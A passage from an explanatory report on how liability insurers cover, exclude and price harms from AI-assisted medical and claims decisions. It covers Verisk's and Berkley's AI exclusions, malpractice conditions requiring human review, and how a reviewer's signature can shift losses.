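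Tracking how often reviewers disagree with the software is cheaper, and many companies could do it with data they already have. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words that each doctor changed in AI-written notes ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and 14.9% of the 960 notes were not edited. A reviewer who never disagrees may not be checking carefully, or the software may be accurate enough to need no correction.

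A higher disagreement rate does little by itself to show that a reviewer catches the software's errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed denials are wrong. One reviewer overturns 20 of the wrong ones, and another overturns 20 denials at random. Both disagree with the software 2% of the time, but the second stops only about one wrong denial. To tell the reviewers apart, the insurer has to pay someone to re-check a random sample of each reviewer's files against the original records, including files where the reviewer agreed with the software.

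## What liability insurers cover, exclude and ask about

When a reviewer misses an error and the injured person sues, a liability insurer may have to pay. Which insurer pays depends on the kind of harm and on who is sued, which can depend on who signed the decision.

Five kinds of policy matter here:

- General liability covers a business for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
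- Professional liability, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers mistakes in professional services. In healthcare it traditionally deals with administrative errors such as billing mistakes, according to EPIC Brokers (2026).
- Medical malpractice insurance covers injuries that patients suffer through their care.
- Directors' and officers' (D&O) liability covers executives whom investors or regulators pursue over how they ran the company.
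- Product liability covers a maker whose product injures someone.

### A wrong diagnosis and a wrong denial

Suppose the software suggests that the man with swollen ankles has heart failure, and his doctor accepts this and prescribes strong water tablets. His blood pressure drug had caused the swelling, which the software overlooked, and the tablets damage his kidneys.

If the patient sues the doctor, her malpractice policy should cover the claim. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reaches the same conclusion about a physician who fails to catch a note that an AI scribe invented. The hospital's general liability policy won't cover the claim because it excludes professional services. If the patient sues the developer, its product liability or errors and omissions policy might pay. The hospital could also try to recover money from the developer, but their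 contract may cap the amount. Directors and officers cover would matter only in a different kind of suit, such as one by investors accusing the developer's executives of exaggerating the tool's accuracy.

Coverage is less certain if no person made the mistake. National Law Review asks what happens if an AI scribe's invented note fills in a prescription automatically. A malpractice policy covers professional services that the insured provides, and the insurer could argue that nobody provided a service in this case.

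Ruth Adler's case is harder to match to a policy. If her plan wrongly refuses the 20 days and she pays for them herself, she has lost money but suffered no injury, so general liability and product liability policies don't apply. The plan's E&O policy is more likely to apply, but liability policies usually don't pay what a company already owed under its own contracts. The plan would probably pay for the 20 days itself and claim only its legal costs and any further damages. No health insurer's E&O policy with an AI clause appears to be public, so outsiders can't check how one would treat the software's part in the refusal.

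An existing exclusion for contractual liability may matter more to her plan than any new exclusion for AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that insurers may invoke existing exclusions, including this one, against AI-related claims. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth rest on its contract with members, so such an exclusion could limit coverage for them even if the policy never mentions AI.

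According to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, cover typically depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology involved. Ruth's lawyer could accuse the plan of breaking its promises, being careless or discriminating against older patients, and each accusation might be covered by a different policy or by none.

### Verisk's three exclusions

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms that the data company Verisk publishes through its Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026, ISO made available three optional exclusions for generative AI. All three, reproduced in PropertyCasualty360 (2025), define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code.

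CG 40 47, the broadest, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy section for products and finished work.

These forms could cost an insured business money. If an insurer's language model wrote to Laura's landlord that she had made a fraudulent claim for spoiled food, Laura might sue for defamation. Either of the first two forms could leave the insurer without general liability cover for the suit. A developer whose language model gave the wrong diagnosis could lose product cover under CG 35 08.

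But the forms have limited effect on cover for professional decisions. They don't change the doctor's malpractice policy, and the hospital's general liability policy already excluded her professional services. Ruth's financial loss isn't one of the three types of harm. In both cases, CG 40 47 mostly excludes claims that general liability policies didn't cover anyway.

The definition is also unclear about some systems. It clearly applies to a language model that drafts Ruth's refusal letter. A tool such as nH Predict returns an estimate, which is arguably a "response", but a policyholder could argue that forecasting discharge dates isn't generative AI in the ordinary sense. If Cigna's PxDx only checks codes against a list, it has learned nothing from data, so the definition probably doesn't apply to it.

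The phrase "arising out of" is a better reason to worry. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job and could lose cover for a later claim on that project. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, written from the policyholders' side, points out, however, that courts read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover. In July 2026, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* said that no leading case had shown how courts would interpret the exclusions.

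### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley goes much further in its form PC 51380, which National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes as intended for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies (fiduciary policies cover people who manage benefit plans). *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a law firm's presentation to Lloyd's underwriters, reprints an absolute exclusion with the same opening. That exclusion removes cover for any claim that stems from the real or alleged use, development or deployment of AI. The user can be "any person or entity", so the exclusion can apply even if the insured company didn't use the AI itself.

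Berkley's definition covers more than generative AI. As Jones Day quotes it, the definition includes any system that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". That would cover language models, nH Predict and the model that gave Dana Brooks 112 points. It might not cover PxDx, since looking up a code in a list is hardly inference.

A human signature doesn't restore the cover, because the list of excluded claims extends to how a company manages its use of AI. If Ruth's plan argued that the real mistake was its doctor's failure to check the software, the insurer could cite a clause excluding claims over "inadequate or deficient policies, practices, procedures, or training relating to Artificial Intelligence". Other clauses exclude claims over alleged breaches of laws that regulate AI and over statements the company made about its AI.

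Hamilton, another insurer, has a form for professional liability policies that falls between Verisk's and Berkley's. According to National Law Review, the form excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, but only if the insured used the AI.

| Exclusion | Policies it changes | Which AI | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Generative | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
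| CG 40 48 | General liability | Generative | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Generative | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Hamilton | Professional liability | Generative, used by the insured | Any claim involving that use |
| Berkley | D&O, E&O and fiduciary | Any AI, used by anyone | Any claim arising from its use, and claims about AI training, AI laws or statements on AI |

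An E&O policy with Berkley's exclusion might cover very little at a company that uses AI for nearly everything. Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* argues that courts may refuse to enforce an exclusion that removes all the cover a policy provides. A plan that buys E&O cover for its claims decisions and uses software on every claim would be well placed to test that argument.

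### How far the exclusions have spread

Insurers quickly filed forms excluding generative AI, but much less is known about how often they use them. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 records of these exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of the 4,078, 2,369 were in force.

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the same 2,369 records, but they don't support its title. A filing lets an insurer add the exclusion to its policies, and one form filed in 40 states presumably makes 40 records. The number of policies with the exclusion could be very small or very large. The count also leaves out insurers in the non-admitted market, where much unusual business insurance is sold.

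Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed Verisk's forms or equivalents by April. But an AIG spokesman said the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited so far.

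Buyers are also resisting. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Lam argues that without the forms, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses at all. Both have a commercial interest, but they could both be right. An exclusion is bad for a business that had silent cover, but good for one that would otherwise get no policy.

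According to the broker Aon, more than 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers is still "silent", meaning the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes it. Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

### Does cover depend on human review?

Few published policy terms require human review. The clearest example is in Medical Protection's *New policy* (2025), which sets out when doctors can get help with claims involving AI. The membership organisation offers help if the system is not fully autonomous and "a human remains as the decision maker". A system is fully autonomous if no clinician keeps oversight or has the final say. Dental Protection applies the same condition to dentists.

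The man's doctor would meet this condition because she made the diagnosis. A doctor who left prescription renewals entirely to software would not meet it and would need other insurance, such as the policy that Doctronic says covers its AI.

It is less clear whether Medical Protection would cover a doctor who agreed with the software after three seconds. She had the final say, but Medical Protection also requires AI to "support – but not replace" clinical judgement, and a three-second approval suggests that it replaced hers. Her protection might therefore be in doubt just when the patient's claim against her is strongest. Medical Protection also excludes product liability claims, including those from a system's "technical limitations". This presumably concerns claims against makers, but a doctor would want to know whether it could apply when she relied on a summary with a missing entry.

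Comparable conditions are hard to find in American malpractice policies. Human review can still affect cover under these policies because it can bear on whether an act counts as a professional service, as in the case of the automatic prescription.

Whether errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers a language model's wrong answer could also depend on whether someone was supposed to check it. An underwriter may be willing to cover a person's failure to notice the model's error but not a fault in the company's own systems, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers who summarise a report by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market.

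System faults worry insurers partly because they repeat. Suppose a lender's software makes the same mistake with 40 customers, and each loses $20,000. The lender's policy has a $50,000 deductible per claim. If the losses count as 40 claims, the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one claim for $800,000, it pays $750,000. With larger losses, the lender might prefer 40 claims, since a single claim could exceed the policy limit. According to the report, it can be difficult to decide whether such losses are one claim or many.

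### What the application form asks

Insurers ask about human review more often than they write it into a policy. Hopkins's first suggested question for application forms is "Who would be checking the output and what are their qualifications?", and the second is about training. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that underwriters have begun to ask for evidence of human-in-the-loop procedures. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA report highlights impact of artificial intelligence on international E&O market* (2025) mentions example questions for underwriters to use.

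An answer on such a form can matter almost as much as a policy term. National Law Review warns that a company that describes its use of AI inaccurately may give the insurer grounds for rescission, or cancelling the policy as if it had never existed. If Ruth's plan wrote that "a physician reviews every denial" and its logs later showed physicians clicking through each one in ten seconds, the insurer could argue that this wasn't a review. The plan would reply that a licensed physician had signed every denial. Asking how long reviewers spend on a file, or how many errors they catch, would prevent this dispute.

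Brokers also recommend human review. Gallagher's *When AI Meets Medicine* advises healthcare organisations to keep a human in the loop, and a specialist quoted by Burns & Wilcox calls hands-on physician oversight "extremely important". This may be good advice for avoiding lawsuits, but it doesn't show that a policy requires human review or that an insurer will pay a claim because a human reviewed the case.

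### Policies that expressly cover AI

Some insurers sell cover for AI risks that others exclude. Testudo, a start-up that works with Lloyd's, designed a policy for businesses that use other companies' generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, it covers financial loss from errors in AI outputs, defamation, and injuries from relying on those outputs, among other things. As described, the policy could cover both the harm to the man's kidneys and Ruth's nursing bill, if generative AI caused the error. Testudo said it would not yet insure companies that develop or customise the models.

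Counterpart, which sells insurance to small businesses, has added AI cover to its professional liability policies, and it says the cover extends to allied health workers. Business Insurance's *Counterpart offering expanded AI coverage* lists AI-generated mistakes, decision errors and biased outputs as covered. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million.

Policy terms can remove much of the cover that an insurer advertises. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the insured can't explain. Under the first kind, a hospital could lose cover when its supplier replaces the model. The second kind could exclude most language models, since developers can't fully explain why a model gave a particular answer. Fenwick also warns that an endorsement listing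 specific AI risks may narrow a policy that previously covered AI errors without mentioning them.

### What malpractice insurers tell doctors

Malpractice insurers publicly advise doctors that they remain responsible for their decisions. The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, reports in *Will Courts Hold Physicians Accountable for AI Decisions?* that early cases still rely on traditional malpractice principles. It also says in *How Is AI Changing Malpractice Insurance and Risk?* (2026) that it continues to defend physicians as new technologies arrive, but this assurance isn't a policy term. Its *Industry and Company News* page directs doctors to guidance on documenting their use of AI and obtaining patients' informed consent.

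Sue Boisvert, a risk manager at the company, predicted in an older interview with MDedge that some clinician would go against an AI recommendation and not record why. Recording the reasons is sensible, but unless insurers also ask for them when doctors agree with the software, a doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis will have a file that looks tidier than the file of a doctor who questioned it.

Payne (2024) reports in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* that guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, a group of medical regulators, similarly leaves responsibility with the physician even if a hospital supplied the AI.

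### How a signature can move the loss

Suppose software makes 1,000 diagnoses a year at a group of clinics. Ten are wrong, and each leads to a $200,000 payment. If the software decides alone and its maker has accepted liability, as LumineticsCore's maker has, the maker or its insurer pays $2 million.

Now suppose the clinics have a doctor sign each diagnosis after three seconds, and she catches none of the errors. The same ten patients are harmed, but they can now sue the doctor. She may be held liable for the software's errors, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, and her malpractice insurer may pay much or all of the $2 million. The maker then has less reason to improve the software, although only the maker can prevent the errors at their source.

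If the doctor instead spends five minutes on each diagnosis and catches four of the ten errors, payments fall to $1.2 million. The review takes about 83 hours and costs roughly $17,000 at $200 an hour, far less than it saves in payments. But if her insurer charges the same premium either way, neither the maker nor the clinics save anything on insurance by paying for those hours.

The incentive is weaker where one organisation bears the loss either way. Ruth's plan legally makes the coverage decision, so its own E&O policy would probably be the relevant one whether or not a doctor signs. The signature could still help the plan present a system fault as a human failure, which Lloyd's underwriters may be more willing to cover.

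Insurers can vary their prices and conditions according to how well people review the AI's work before signing off. In the example, a malpractice insurer could cut the premium by up to $800,000 for clinics that can show their review catches 40% of errors, and offer no discount to clinics where doctors approve the AI's output without checking it. The Lloyd's report predicts that prices will reflect how well a firm governs its AI, and Francis-Pike and colleagues expect firms with strong controls to get better terms. According to Hindustan Times, insurers often base policies for AI risks on simulation tests of how often the system errs, which also gives an outsider a reason to audit it.

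Insurers can base premiums on the quality of human review only if they measure it. Counterpart evaluates applicants on more than 2,000 data points about governance, compliance and responsible use, according to Business Insurance, but these may not include the share of errors that reviewers catch. An insurer could ask for results from tests with planted errors or from second checks of reviewed files, and charge more if a company has neither.

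Even an insurer that measured all this would base its premiums on the expected cost of lawsuits, which reflect only a small part of the harm. If Ruth's health plan wrongly refuses coverage and she pays the bill without complaining, the plan's liability insurer loses nothing. Most patients never appeal a denial, and presumably fewer sue than appeal. Premiums can therefore reward review that prevents expensive misdiagnoses, but they give a health plan little reason to catch wrong denials that nobody contests.
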